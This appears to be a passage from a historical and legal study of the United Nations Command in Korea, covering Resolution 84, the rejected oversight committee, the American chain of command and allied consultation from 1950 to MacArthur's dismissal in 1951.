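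All this links the force to the UN without showing that the UN controlled it. The UN did not direct the fighting and received reports only afterwards. Richard Baxter, the American government's leading expert on the law of war at the time, concluded that the troops had the UN's name and flag but "cannot in strict law be said to comprise United Nations troops". North Korea's admission to the UN in 1991 makes it even harder to argue that they were a UN force. The armistice only suspended the fighting, so if the UN had been a party to the war, it would have admitted a state with which it was still technically at war.

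### A coalition that the UN recommended

The best-known statement of this view is by Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General from 1992 to 1996. Creamer's *The United Nations Command and the Sending States* reports that Boutros-Ghali remarked, while crossing the border between the Koreas on Christmas Eve 1993, that he had not authorized the UN flag at Panmunjom, the truce village in the DMZ. About six months later he wrote to North Korea's foreign minister that the Council had not established the unified command as a subsidiary organ under its control, but had "merely recommended the creation of such a command" and specified that it be under American authority. He concluded, as quoted in Asia Times, that dissolving the command was "a matter within the competence of the Government of the United States" and not the responsibility of any UN organ.

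The first part of the letter follows the text of Resolution 84 closely, but the conclusion goes further. The Council can presumably withdraw its own recommendation, and Starr and Johnson assumed in 1972 that it could repeal the resolution. Boutros-Ghali himself reportedly suggested in 1993 that the Council should dissolve the UNC. A Secretary-General's letter does not bind the Council, which is better placed to interpret its own resolution.

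Still, the Secretariat has kept to his account of what the Council created. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, restated it on 17 September 2018 in her *Security Council Briefing on Non-Proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea*. She said that the UNC, despite its name, was not a UN operation or body, did not come under UN command and control, received no funding from the UN budget and did not report to the Secretariat. But she also treated "United Nations Command" and "Unified Command" as two names for the same thing, although Washington had distinguished between them in 1950.

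Wayne Eyre, a Canadian general who was then the UNC's deputy commander, acknowledged to reporters that it "has no direct relationship" with the UN, though it still flew the UN flag and sent the UN an annual report through the American government.

### An American command using the UN's name

The Secretariat accepts that the UN does not command, fund or supervise the UNC. North Korea, Russia and China go further, arguing that the United States therefore should not use the UN's name. Resolution 84 permits use of the UN flag only during operations against North Korean forces, which the armistice stopped in 1953. Both Koreas are now UN members, and the name can mislead people about who is making a decision.

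Russia gave an example at the Council meeting where DiCarlo spoke, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2018). Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the UNC had stopped specialists from inspecting railway track that the two Koreas planned to reconnect. Press comment had then suggested that the United Nations was blocking an inter-Korean project. Nebenzia accused the UNC of using the UN's name "as a shield", and called it "legal nonsense" to preserve a command that put the UN on one side of a civil war between two of its members. China's ambassador, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same meeting that the UNC was "not legitimate" and that its name did not reflect reality.

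China repeated the charge in November 2023, when defence ministers and representatives of UNC states met in Seoul. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told reporters that the command had "no legal basis", according to VOI's *China Says UN Command on Korean Peninsula Outdated*. On the same occasion, North Korea called the UNC an American "war tool" and demanded its dissolution, Daum News' *North Korea calls UN command a 'war tool' of U.S* reports. South Korea's Unification Ministry dismissed the demand as "far-fetched".

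North Korea makes two complaints, one about the command's UN label and one about its legality. In 2019 one of its diplomats called the UNC a "ghost entity" that only used the UN's name, and said former Secretary-General Kofi Annan had confirmed American control (UPI, 2019). The Secretariat's own statements support much of this first complaint. North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, has also called the command "illegally established" (NK News, *North Korean diplomat calls for dismantling ‘illegally established’ UN Command*). The Secretariat's statements do not support that claim, since they describe a command that the Council recommended, and DiCarlo cited Resolution 84 without questioning it.

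The labelling complaint has weaknesses too. The Council adopted the name in Resolution 88. The United States has accepted some limit on the use of the UN flag, telling the Council in 1975 that the flag flew only at facilities directly associated with carrying out the armistice. North Korea signed that armistice with the UNC's commander, and in October 1996 every Council member, including Russia and China, approved a statement that the armistice remained in force. Neither North Korea nor the Council members accepted everything the UNC claims about itself by accepting the armistice.

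The evidence best supports describing the UNC as a coalition that the Council recommended and the United States created. This description is consistent with the flag and the reports, without implying that the UN controlled the command or that the resolution was void. The critics still have a fair point about the name. Even Britain, a contributing state, told the 2018 meeting that the UNC was a legacy of the 1950s and "highly unusual". South Korea's ambassador did not argue the law, objecting only that the UNC's status was not on the agenda.

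### What a vote in a rival's absence costs

In 2018, during a dispute about a railway, Nebenzia reminded the Council that the Soviet Union had boycotted the meetings that produced the mandate 68 years earlier, and that the Nationalists had held China's seat. A permanent member that never consented to the mandate can raise such an objection whenever the command does something it dislikes. Two permanent members have been able to do this since 1971, when the People's Republic replaced the Nationalist government that had held China's seat when Resolution 84 passed.

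The United States had little choice in July 1950. A Soviet delegate would almost certainly have vetoed the resolution, and South Korea could not wait for a better vote. A drafter in the same position may reasonably go ahead with the vote while a rival is absent, but should expect that rival to contest its validity for as long as the mandate lasts. The essential powers should therefore have a second legal basis that does not depend on the vote. In Korea, self-defence provided one for those powers, but not for the use of the UN name and flag.

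## Choosing who commands: the oversight committee that was rejected

Between 3 and 7 July 1950, governments at the United Nations had to decide whether the United States would direct the war in Korea alone or with a committee of other states. They agreed that the United States would command the troops but disagreed about how much other governments would learn during the war, and through whom.

### The Secretary-General's proposal

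Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, needed a way to use members' offers of help. He wrote a memorandum asking the American government to direct the forces, and on 3 July he circulated a draft resolution to the American, British and French delegations. The resolution would have set up a "Committee on Coordination of Assistance for Korea". According to Korean War Online, the committee would have coordinated all offers of help, encouraged members to keep taking part, and received reports from the commander in the field. Lie did not specify how far the committee's control would extend.

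Lie also had a political motive. In *Chief Administrator or Political ‘Moderator’?*, a history of the Secretary-General's office, Barnes (2019) writes that Lie's "deeper purpose" was to keep the UN "in the picture" and stop Washington from dominating the operation completely. Barnes cites an American telegram of 29 June for this, so Washington seems to have known what Lie wanted before it saw his resolution.

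Accounts differ on who would have sat on the committee. Barnes describes a committee of the other contributing states. *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, a volume of papers from a congress on military history, relies on Lie's memoirs and adds South Korea to the troop contributors. Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, understood at the time that Lie wanted five members of the Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, India and Norway. Lie may have changed his plan as he discussed it.

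The choice between a committee of contributors and one of Council members would have mattered to the contributors, because only Britain, among the first five states whose offers of forces Washington accepted, had a seat on the Council. A committee of contributors would have given a voice to the states that were putting their ships and aircraft under American officers. A committee of Council members would have let the Council follow how the United States used its mandate, but it would have excluded the other four and included India, which was neutral.

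Britain and France considered the proposal sympathetically. Norway, Lie's own country, apparently favoured it too.

### The two paragraphs that Acheson held back

On 4 July Acheson sent a revised draft resolution to the American delegation at the UN. In his covering telegram, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Mission*, he told the delegation to find "some other friendly member of the Council" to introduce the text, because it recommended an American command and asked the United States to name the commander. He also wanted the delegation to consult all the friendly members beforehand and try to agree on the wording.

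Acheson much preferred the draft to stop at its sixth paragraph. Paragraphs 7 and 8 dealt with a Security Council committee, and the delegation was to submit them only if "strong pressure" for a committee developed, to meet that pressure and "stave off less desirable proposals", presumably including Lie's.

According to Schnabel and Watson, the committee proposed in the draft would have received the American government's reports on the unified command. It would also have passed members' offers of assistance to the command and advised the Council on what members were doing to support the resolutions of 25 and 27 June. None of these tasks involved strategy, the choice of commander or the use of troops. The committee would have had five members, and Acheson was willing to let the Council choose them.

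The United States still wanted some say over the membership. Acheson objected to Lie's list because it had no Latin American state, and proposed replacing Norway with Cuba or Ecuador, preferably Cuba. He did not object to Lie serving as the committee's rapporteur, the member who prepares its reports. A State Department official explained privately that this arrangement was meant to keep Konstantin Zinchenko out of the committee's administration. Zinchenko, a Soviet citizen, was the Assistant Secretary-General in charge of Security Council affairs, and his department would normally have handled the committee's papers, at a time when the Soviet Union was denouncing the war.

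South Korea would have had no guaranteed place on the committee. Acheson did not mind if the committee invited it to take part in discussions, but he opposed writing this into the resolution. He thought other states would then want invitations too, and that the argument could delay the vote.

### What the Joint Chiefs feared

The State Department sent the draft to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the same day, and they replied on 5 July. They did not object to a unified command or to reporting to the Council, but they asked to replace "periodic reports" with "reports as appropriate", which they thought would make the reporting requirement "realistic and practicable". That change removed the only hint of a timetable from the resolution. The Joint Chiefs also wanted only the commander's headquarters to fly the UN flag, because they feared confusion if every contingent carried it into combat. The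 final text left that decision to the unified command.

The Chiefs' most serious objection was to the committee. They expected difficulties if a UN body came between the American government and its general. According to Korean War Online, they accepted that the committee might never try to control military operations, but they opposed it because of the possibility that it would.

The Chiefs also worried about their own commander, MacArthur. If the United Nations dealt directly with him about offers of troops, he would accept or refuse allied forces without the president and his advisers having a say. He would judge each offer by the needs of his own theatre, but the decision could affect relations with many governments. The Chiefs therefore wanted to keep MacArthur out of political decisions as well as the UN out of military ones.

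The Chiefs recognized that the government might need a committee for political reasons, and they set conditions for one. The committee would have to keep strictly to the tasks in the draft and could not exercise "operational control", meaning authority to assign tasks to the forces and direct them. It would communicate with the unified command only through the American government, and MacArthur and the Council would have no direct contact.

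These conditions largely answer the Chiefs' objections. The committee could not have bypassed the president if it could speak only to Washington, or directed a battle if it could only handle offers and read reports. The remaining worry was that it would gradually acquire more power than the text gave it. That was reasonable, since people who receive reports on a war tend to question how it is being fought, but it is a reason to draft the committee's powers tightly, as the Chiefs advised.

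Schnabel and Watson credit the Chiefs with keeping the committee out of the resolution. The Chiefs seem to have played a smaller role, because Acheson had stated his preference for a text without a committee the day before they replied. Barnes writes that the Truman administration opposed Lie's idea outright because it did not want to share responsibility with other states. Barnes may be right about the committee Lie wanted, but Acheson's telegram shows that his department would accept a weaker one if other governments insisted.

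### Britain and France introduce the resolution

The other governments did not insist on a committee. On 7 July Britain and France, the two permanent members that had been sympathetic to the idea, jointly introduced a resolution without one. Four days later Ernest Davies, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the government had authorized its delegate to sponsor the text with the French, but he did not mention the American role in drafting it (Hansard, 1950).

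The UN Security Council's *476th Meeting* (1950) records the British delegate, Sir Gladwyn Jebb, explaining the text to the Council. He apologized for the short notice and admitted that some members could not have seen some of the phrases in the latest version. He argued that a unified command was essential to avoid confusion. If states had signed the agreements on standing forces that Article 43 of the Charter provided for, he said, the Council would have acted differently, probably under Article 42. Without them, it could act only under Article 39, by recommending measures to individual members. He concluded that neither the United Nations nor the Council could appoint a commander, and that the Council could only recommend that one of its members do so.

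Jebb's speech gives the sponsors' view of the resolution's legal basis and explains why the Council placed the command under a state. But his reasoning does not rule out oversight, because if the Council could ask the United States for reports, it could also ask a committee to read them.

Jebb addressed the committee only indirectly, saying that his government saw no real need for further machinery, at least for the time being, despite suggestions in the press and elsewhere. He said a Council acting under Article 39 had no executive functions, so it needed only to make sure that members' separate efforts were well coordinated. It would look at the American reports from time to time and could consider further steps if necessary.

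Lie had designed his committee to coordinate those efforts. In practice, the Council had only one chance to create it, despite the suggestion that it could return to the matter later, because the Soviet delegate came back twenty-five days after the vote and could then veto any new arrangement.

### From the president to the field

The resolution asked the United States to name a commander, and the American government built the rest of the chain of command from its own institutions. Below the president, every link in July 1950 was a military office:

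| Level | Who held it | Part in the Korean operation |
|---|---|---|
| President | Harry Truman | Acted for the United States as the Council's "executive agent" |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Chairman: General Omar Bradley | Truman's agents for Korea, giving strategic direction |
| Army Chief of Staff | General J. Lawton Collins | Represented the Joint Chiefs in Korean operations |
| Army operations staff | General Charles Bolte | Handled operational details for Collins |
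| Commander in Tokyo | General Douglas MacArthur | Commanded the combined forces |
| Eighth Army in Korea | General Walton Walker | Directed the fighting on the ground |

The Secretary of Defense normally carried the Chiefs' advice to the president, and State and Defense Department officials worked out the political questions between them. No UN body was part of this arrangement at any level. According to *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, the Secretary-General appointed a liaison officer to the command, and the United States used its reports to inform the Council rather than to ask it for guidance.

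MacArthur did not set up the United Nations Command until 24 or 25 July (the two official histories differ by a day), when American troops had been fighting for about three weeks. The Joint Chiefs had formally appointed him on 10 July, and two days later he had put the Eighth Army in charge of ground operations. Collins had presented him with a UN flag in Tokyo on 14 July. The new command's general headquarters was in effect that of the US Far East Command with a larger mission.

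According to Defense Media Network's *The Coalition War*, each contributing state could have a liaison section of up to three representatives at the headquarters, and MacArthur's staff coordinated their work. Each state could therefore pass messages to the American staff, but the contributors had no collective right to answers.

The Council had addressed its recommendation only to UN members, so South Korea, which was not a member, placed its forces under MacArthur separately. On 14 July President Syngman Rhee wrote to MacArthur through the American ambassador, assigning him "command authority over all land, sea and air forces of the Republic of Korea". MacArthur could exercise that authority himself or delegate it to commanders in Korea or the nearby seas. The Eighth Army took command of the South Korean army.

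Rhee's short letter set a limit on how long the command arrangement would last, which the Council had not done in Resolution 84 a week earlier. He gave up command only "during the period of continuation of the present state of hostilities". This limit was vague, since lawyers could argue about whether the armistice had ended the "state of hostilities".

In 1951, after Truman had dismissed him, MacArthur told the Senate that his connection with the United Nations had been "largely nominal" and that the controls over him were "exactly the same as though the forces under me were all Americans." He had quarrelled with Washington by then, but documents from the previous summer support him on this point. In July 1950 the Joint Chiefs' strategic planners had noted that the Council had not created a chain of command to MacArthur or authorized him to deal with the UN directly. They took the words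 "under the United States" to mean that everything should pass through the American government.

American officials also recorded their view that the unified command was the United States government itself. In the State Department's *Draft of a Proposed Communication by President Truman*, written for Lie in April 1951, Truman would have reported as head of "the Government requested by the United Nations to act as the Unified Command".

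### Who supplied the troops

People who defend American control often point to the size of the American contribution. By early August 1950 fifteen UN members had made military contributions, but Barnes finds that more than 90 per cent of the troops were American. The UNC's strength on 27 July 1953, the day of the armistice, shows a more complicated picture once South Korea's forces are included:

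| Forces under the UNC, 27 July 1953 | Strength | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 590,911 | 63.3% |
| United States | 302,483 | 32.4% |
| All other contributing states | 39,570 | 4.2% |
| Total | 932,964 | 100% |

Not counting South Koreans, the United States supplied about 88 per cent of the force, and three years of appeals to other governments had hardly changed that share. If control should follow contribution, it is hard to see how the other outside states, which together supplied 4 per cent of the whole force including South Koreans, could have expected to share command.

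But the same principle would have given South Korea a large say, because it supplied almost twice as many people as the United States. South Korea had no vote in the Council and no command over its own army, and Acheson's draft did not promise it a place on the committee. Headcounts do understate the American role, since they leave out the aircraft, ships and supplies that everyone else depended on. The United States commanded because it had those things and because the South Korean army had nearly collapsed in the first week of the war. A capability that the others cannot replace gives a state more bargaining power than numbers do, and a commanding state usually has this kind of advantage.

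### The arrangement in 2026

An instruction the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued on 5 May 2026 keeps the essentials of the system their predecessors designed in 1950. The United States directs the UNC and decides at its own discretion which states may be members. The command's activities must align with American national strategy.

The membership rule goes further than anything in Resolution 84, which was addressed to every UN member that provided forces. Under the instruction, the United States grants membership in the command. A contributing state that disagrees with American policy has no committee to appeal to, and a state that wants to join needs Washington's agreement rather than the Council's.

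The rule on strategy could also create a conflict. The Council's stated aim concerned Korea and the surrounding area, while American national strategy covers the whole world and changes with each administration. The two may often agree, since the United States has good reasons to want the armistice to hold. If they diverge, the commander's superior in Washington can enforce American strategy, but the commander has no superior at the UN who can enforce the Council's aim.

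Other countries have a more visible place in the headquarters than they had in Tokyo. The deputy commander in April 2026 was an Australian, Lieutenant General Scott Winter, according to the United Nations Command's *UNC Deputy Commander Welcomes Commonwealth Chiefs of Army for Strategic Dialogue* (2026). That month he received the army chiefs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom at the headquarters and the truce village. A deputy sees how the command works and can advise its commander every day, which is worth more than a liaison section of three. But a deputy serves under the American commander and cannot overrule him on behalf of the contributing states.

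### One commander, with or without a committee

The military case for a single command was strong in July 1950. On 12 July the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee reported that nine North Korean divisions, with about 80,000 men and at least 100 modern tanks, faced one understrength American division. It judged that they could threaten Pusan, the main port still in South Korean hands, within two weeks. No group of governments could have run a retreat under those conditions. A single chain of command also makes it clear who gave an order, while committee members can blame each other for a bad one.

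The Joint Chiefs had settled the question of command before Lie circulated his proposal. On 30 June they decided that each contributor should place its forces under MacArthur, and the early contributors did so.

Speed is a weaker argument against the committee in Acheson's draft, because that committee would have handled offers of help rather than directed operations. Washington was not especially quick at handling offers itself. On 1 July the Secretary of the Army, Frank Pace, asked the Joint Chiefs whether the United States should do more to encourage contributions and which forces would be useful, and they took two weeks to answer. The approval process also did not delay urgent help, because none of the early contributors waited for formal American approval before committing their forces. A Dutch destroyer, for example, already had orders to go into action when the Chiefs approved it on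 5 July.

A committee would probably have helped with Lie's appeal of 14 July for ground troops. Britain and France were angry that nobody had consulted them, and complained to the Americans that Lie had exceeded his authority. According to Barnes, Lie told Lester Pearson, the Canadian foreign minister, that he had expected the American delegation to explain the appeal to other governments, but that it had not. Lie had planned for his committee to encourage UN members to contribute, among other tasks. Its members could have read the appeal before it went out, and the British and French might have told him that several governments had no troops to spare and would be embarrassed to refuse.

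A committee might have been more valuable after the Soviet Union returned to the Council. *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare* argues that once the United States had rejected a committee, Washington was bound to take political control, because no other UN body could exercise it. The Council was deadlocked, and the General Assembly was too large and included the Communist states. But a committee created in July could have kept working, since abolishing it would have required a new resolution, which the Western permanent members could have vetoed. It would have given a few governments a regular right to information and a place to object, although it would not have controlled the war and a Soviet veto could have stopped the Council from acting on its advice.

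A committee would still have carried risks. A Soviet official in the Secretariat might have seen its papers, and a neutral member such as India might have used it to press for a settlement that the United States opposed. The Council could have reduced both risks by choosing the members and staff carefully. The sounder design would have been a single American command with a small committee of contributors that could receive reports and comment on them through Washington but not give orders. The Joint Chiefs said they could accept something close to this if they had to.

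Britain, France and Norway, the three states named as sympathetic to Lie's committee, all voted for Resolution 84, which passed without a vote to spare. Before the vote, any one of them could have made its support conditional on a committee, and Acheson had already authorized his delegation to offer one under pressure. The three governments may not have known that, and with South Korea's army in retreat they had good reason not to put the resolution at risk. Once it passed, the United States no longer needed their votes to keep its command.

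## Limiting the objective and consulting the contributors

After 7 July 1950, no contributing state had a vote on how the United States fought the war. The United States still had to reconcile its plans with the objective in the mandate and deal with partners who could cause trouble if ignored. The objective was a weak limit because the United States interpreted it. The partners' influence is harder to judge, because American leaders had their own reasons for caution, above all the fear of a world war with the Soviet Union.

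### How the objective came to cover North Korea

The Security Council had recommended helping South Korea to "repel the armed attack" and to "restore international peace and security in the area". An army could finish the first task by driving the North Koreans back over the 38th parallel, where Resolution 82 had told them to go. The second task had no obvious limit, because a government could argue that the area would not be secure while North Korea still had an army, or even while Korea was divided.

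American officials began to work out the meaning in August, when the UNC still held only the south-eastern corner of the country. *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* (Allison and Emmerson, 1950), a State Department draft of 21 August, repeated both of the Council's phrases as the command's current military objective. *United States Courses of Action in Korea* (Barco, 1950) recorded a meeting on 25 August at which senior officials discussed whether to restrict ground operations north of the parallel at all. Another State Department paper linked the question to General Assembly resolutions of 1947, 1948 and 1949, which were part of a UN effort to make Korea independent and united.

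On 1 September, Lay (1950) sent *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, a staff draft known as NSC 81, to the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy. The staff found "a clear legal basis" for whatever operations north of the 38th parallel were necessary to make the North Korean forces withdraw. But they found that unifying Korea by force was "not clearly authorized" by the existing UN resolutions, so the United States would need UN approval first. They also set two non-legal conditions. The United States should not act if there was a substantial risk of general war, and even if the risk was small, it should act only with the support of the great majority of UN members.

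The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the first draft unrealistic because they thought it envisaged stopping at the parallel. Truman approved a revised version on 11 September. The first draft had ruled out using non-Korean troops "in any circumstances" along the Manchurian border and in the province next to the Soviet Union. The revision said only that keeping them out "should be the policy".

Four days later MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the invading army began to collapse. On 21 September Truman told a reporter that the United Nations would decide whether to cross the parallel. On 27 September, with Truman's approval, the Joint Chiefs gave MacArthur a new military objective, "the destruction of the North Korean Armed Forces", and authorized ground operations in the North to achieve it. The authorization applied only if no major Soviet or Chinese force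 had entered North Korea and neither government had announced or threatened that it would intervene. Washington made this decision three days before the General Assembly received a draft resolution on the subject.

On 29 September George Marshall, the new Secretary of Defense, sent MacArthur a message showing that this order of events suited other governments too. Marshall wanted MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north. He explained that UN members evidently wished "not to be confronted with necessity of a vote" on the parallel, and would rather find that MacArthur had crossed it out of military necessity. MacArthur answered that he regarded all of Korea as open to his operations unless the enemy surrendered. When he proposed to say so publicly, the Joint Chiefs told him to make no announcement and "let action determine the matter". By 2 October South Korean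 units were up to thirty miles inside the North.

### What Resolution 376(V) added

The Soviet Union could now veto any Security Council action, so the United States took its case to the General Assembly. American delegates helped to write the resolution but let Britain and seven other sponsors introduce it, much as Britain and France had sponsored Resolution 84. The UN General Assembly's *The problem of the independence of Korea* (1950) records that Resolution 376(V) passed on 7 October by 47 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions.

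The Assembly recommended that "all appropriate steps be taken to ensure conditions of stability throughout Korea". It also recommended elections under UN auspices to form a single government, and said that UN forces should stay in any part of Korea only as long as those aims required. It did not mention the 38th parallel or the use of force in these recommendations. Nor did it say what should happen if North Korea refused to take part, although North Korea had barred UN representatives from its territory even before the war.

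Supporters of the advance had a serious military argument. Alfred Katzin, the Secretary-General's representative in Korea, had warned in August that even a short halt at the parallel would let the enemy rebuild and threaten the South again. India and Yugoslavia objected that the resolution went beyond the original aim of repelling the invasion. The UN General Assembly's *292nd Plenary Meeting* (1950) records the Polish delegate, Wierblowski, complaining that the resolution gave MacArthur full power in Korea. He also recalled that India had proposed a sub-committee to seek a compromise between the Western and Soviet drafts. By his count, twenty-four states voted for that proposal and three abstained, although the American delegate had urged the committee to reject it. Wierblowski was hostile to the resolution, but his figures suggest that more governments had doubts about the advance than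 the final vote shows.

The Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that the resolution was "general overall guidance" and not a directive. The American government believed it reinforced an authority already implicit in the Council's recommendation of 27 June. On that reading, the Assembly added political support but no new power. But the NSC staff had thought that unification by force would need UN approval, and a recommendation about "stability" is a vague way to give it.

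MacArthur took the Assembly's resolution as an order. He later told the Senate that his mission had been "to clear out all North Korea, to unify it and to liberalize it". Acheson thought that the majority in the Assembly would never have accepted this interpretation. Schnabel and Watson also consider it mistaken but not far-fetched, since in the preamble the Assembly recalled its earlier calls for unification and noted that nobody had yet achieved it. Officials in Washington disagreed about the objective too. At a National Security Council meeting in May 1951, one speaker said that the United States had never made unification a military objective, and General Collins, the Army Chief of Staff, replied that the UN commander had been under orders to clear the Communists from all of Korea.

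The allies asked for little before the crossing. On 5 October the British Chiefs of Staff suggested that all troops except the South Koreans halt at the parallel for a week or two to give North Korea a chance to surrender. General Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that "this is just about what we are doing", since MacArthur had already broadcast a call for surrender. Meanwhile, the British delegation in New York was sponsoring the resolution that Washington would use to support the advance. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, sent a more urgent warning through the Indian ambassador, saying that China would intervene if American troops crossed, but not if South Korean troops crossed alone. Truman suspected a bluff, partly because he distrusted the ambassador. American troops began the full invasion on 9 October.

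On 24 October MacArthur removed the remaining geographical limit himself by authorizing his commanders to use any of their ground forces to secure all of North Korea. When the Joint Chiefs reminded him of the restriction near the borders, he replied that they had called it only "a matter of policy" and that military necessity required the change. They did not countermand his order. In mid-November, after the first clashes with Chinese troops, Britain proposed demilitarizing the whole area north of the peninsula's narrow waist. Acheson was sympathetic to a buffer zone but persuaded the British not to present their plan at the UN. At the end of the month a much larger Chinese offensive drove the UNC back.

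A review reproduced in *child of conflict bruce cumings editor* (2024) credits the historian William Stueck with showing that the American government, not just MacArthur, authorized the crossing. Stueck judged the crossing a mistake. The allies could not have done much to restrain this decision, because most of them agreed with it. A fixed geographical limit in Resolution 84 would at least have forced an open vote on the advance, and several governments were glad to avoid one.

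### How Washington consulted its partners

The State Department regularly briefed the contributing states' ambassadors in Washington on the fighting and the diplomacy. The ambassadors asked questions and passed on their governments' concerns, but they had no vote, and the mandate did not require the meetings. A government that wanted to change American policy usually had to approach Truman, Acheson or the Joint Chiefs directly, and Britain was much better placed to do so than Ethiopia or Colombia.

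An understanding with Britain delayed an attack in early November 1950. Without asking Washington, MacArthur had ordered his air force to destroy the Korean ends of the bridges over the Yalu River, on the border with China. Officials in Washington learned of the plan about three hours before the bombers were due to take off. Dean Rusk, an Assistant Secretary of State, pointed out that the United States had promised to consult the British before doing anything that might affect Manchuria, the part of China across the river. Acheson telephoned Truman, and the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border.

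The promise to Britain stopped the operation for a few hours, but MacArthur protested that the delay threatened his army with destruction. Truman gave way, and the raids began on 8 November, about a day late.

### Pursuing aircraft into Manchuria, November 1950

By November, Communist jets were crossing the Yalu from Manchuria, attacking American aircraft and returning to safety. MacArthur and the Joint Chiefs wanted to let pilots follow them six or eight miles into Chinese airspace, a practice known as "hot pursuit". Marshall, Acheson and Truman agreed, but were reluctant to give permission without consulting the other countries with forces in Korea.

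On 13 November the State Department put the idea to Britain, Canada, Australia, France and the Netherlands. All five opposed it. They feared the war would spread, and wanted the UN to announce a decision and test China's reaction before any aircraft crossed. The American ambassador in The Hague warned that the Dutch and perhaps other NATO members might dissociate themselves from an American decision to go ahead alone. Washington did not authorize the pursuit.

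This is the clearest case of restraint by allies in the war, because the president and his main advisers had already agreed on what they wanted to do. But the restraint did little harm. Schnabel and Watson note that enemy air attacks never became serious enough to force a decision, and within three weeks the UNC had retreated so far from the border that the State Department thought hot pursuit hardly mattered. American officials had also received a report that the Soviet air force would join in if UN aircraft bombed Manchuria. If the enemy's jets had done real damage to the retreating army, the five governments would probably have lost the argument.

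### Attlee and the atomic bomb, December 1950

Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington on 4 December, after Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb was under consideration. Attlee had met the French prime minister two days earlier and spoke for much of Western Europe. He wanted a say over the bomb, a ceasefire, and a greater willingness to make concessions to China, including a seat at the United Nations. The British also proposed a committee to direct the war.

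The State Department had advised Truman beforehand to express his desire to "move in step" with Britain on the bomb but to make no commitment that limited his freedom. In private, Truman went further and told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing, and Truman refused. The public statement recorded only the president's hope that he would never have to use the bomb and his desire to keep the prime minister informed.

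The British did not get the committee they wanted. When Attlee said Europeans felt that MacArthur was "running the show", Marshall and Bradley defended the general. Bradley added that governments unhappy with the conduct of the war "would be given assistance in withdrawing". Truman reminded his guests that the UN had asked the United States to set up a unified command, and said he would run it for as long as the UN wanted him to.

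There is little evidence that Attlee's visit kept the atomic bomb out of Korea, though it is often remembered that way. The Joint Chiefs' planners had studied using atomic weapons against Soviet intervention or to avert a disaster during an evacuation, but the Joint Chiefs had acted on neither study. *Within Limits*, a US Air Force history, describes the restriction to conventional weapons and the ban on bombing China as limits that Americans set for themselves. Attlee and Truman also agreed to seek a ceasefire, but an American position paper had recommended one at the 38th parallel the day before Attlee arrived. He probably helped to confirm a decision that Washington was already making.

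Truman did not give way on the main disagreements. He refused to trade Taiwan or China's UN seat for a ceasefire, and the British accepted that giving up Taiwan would be too great a concession. Attlee opposed any reprisals against China if it drove the UNC from Korea. The Americans chose not to press that question, and leaving it open suited both governments.

### Naming China an aggressor, early 1951

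The allies had more influence at the United Nations, where the United States needed their votes. On 3 January 1951, after China had begun a new offensive and rejected a ceasefire proposal, Acheson asked American diplomats to sound out other governments about a resolution condemning China. Most of those governments worried more about the quarrel leading to general war than about China's conduct.

On 11 January the UN's three-member ceasefire commission produced a new plan for an immediate ceasefire, the withdrawal of armed forces and steps towards unification. It also proposed a body including the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Communist China to settle Far Eastern questions, among them the status of Taiwan and China's seat at the UN. Washington had only a few hours to respond. Acheson called the choice "murderous", because supporting the plan would cause an outcry in the United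 States, while opposing it would make Washington look like the obstacle to peace. He advised Truman to support it, gambling that China would refuse.

China refused on 17 January, and the United States introduced its own resolution three days later. The State Department had prepared a milder version without the word "aggression", in case it would win many more votes, but chose the stronger one. The Assembly adopted it with amendments on 1 February as Resolution 498(V), by 44 votes to 7 with 9 abstentions.

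The allies delayed the condemnation of China and weakened the measures that followed. The resolution set up one committee to seek a settlement and another to consider further measures against China. The second committee could postpone its report if the first was making progress. It met in February and in March appointed a subcommittee, which first met on 19 April. The Assembly did not recommend an embargo on arms and strategic goods until 18 May.

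Without pressure from other governments, Washington would probably still have condemned China, and sooner, but it is much less likely that it would have endorsed talks about Taiwan on a few hours' notice during a hostile Senate debate. The allies may also have influenced the choice of sanctions. On 12 January the Joint Chiefs had listed a naval blockade of China as a measure to prepare for and impose later, depending on circumstances. The State Department had already warned in December that a blockade would probably not win UN approval and might bring in the Soviet Union. These two reasons against a blockade cannot be separated now, and the officials may not have separated them either.

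The American delegation's draft instructions also show the limit of what the allies obtained. According to the instructions, the resolution did not authorize attacks on mainland China, but the United States reserved the right to bomb airfields in Manchuria if China used them for large-scale attacks on UN troops. It would tell the contributing states in advance "if possible". The Joint Chiefs objected even to that, because there might not be time and a warning could leak.

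### MacArthur's ultimatum and dismissal

By March 1951 the UNC had retaken Seoul and was again close to the 38th parallel. A State Department draft from February had warned that a second general advance would "create a severe crisis within the free world" and might lead some allies to withdraw their troops. It also acknowledged that an advance would need large reinforcements, and questioned whether sending them would be wise even if they were available. The United States now sought a settlement near the old border, for both military and diplomatic reasons.

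Truman planned to announce that the UNC was ready to discuss a ceasefire. Officials revised the text with the Joint Chiefs and sent it to the other governments with forces in Korea for approval. The Joint Chiefs told MacArthur on 20 March that an announcement was coming. On 24 March he issued his own statement, in which he mocked China's military power and warned that a UN decision to attack its coast and interior would risk its collapse. He offered to meet the enemy commander to find a way to achieve the UN's political objectives.

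Allied governments immediately asked whether American policy had changed. The planned announcement was now useless, and Truman later wrote that he decided at this point to dismiss MacArthur. On 5 April, a Republican leader in Congress read out a letter in which MacArthur attacked the priority given to Europe and declared that there was "no substitute for victory". Truman removed MacArthur on 11 April.

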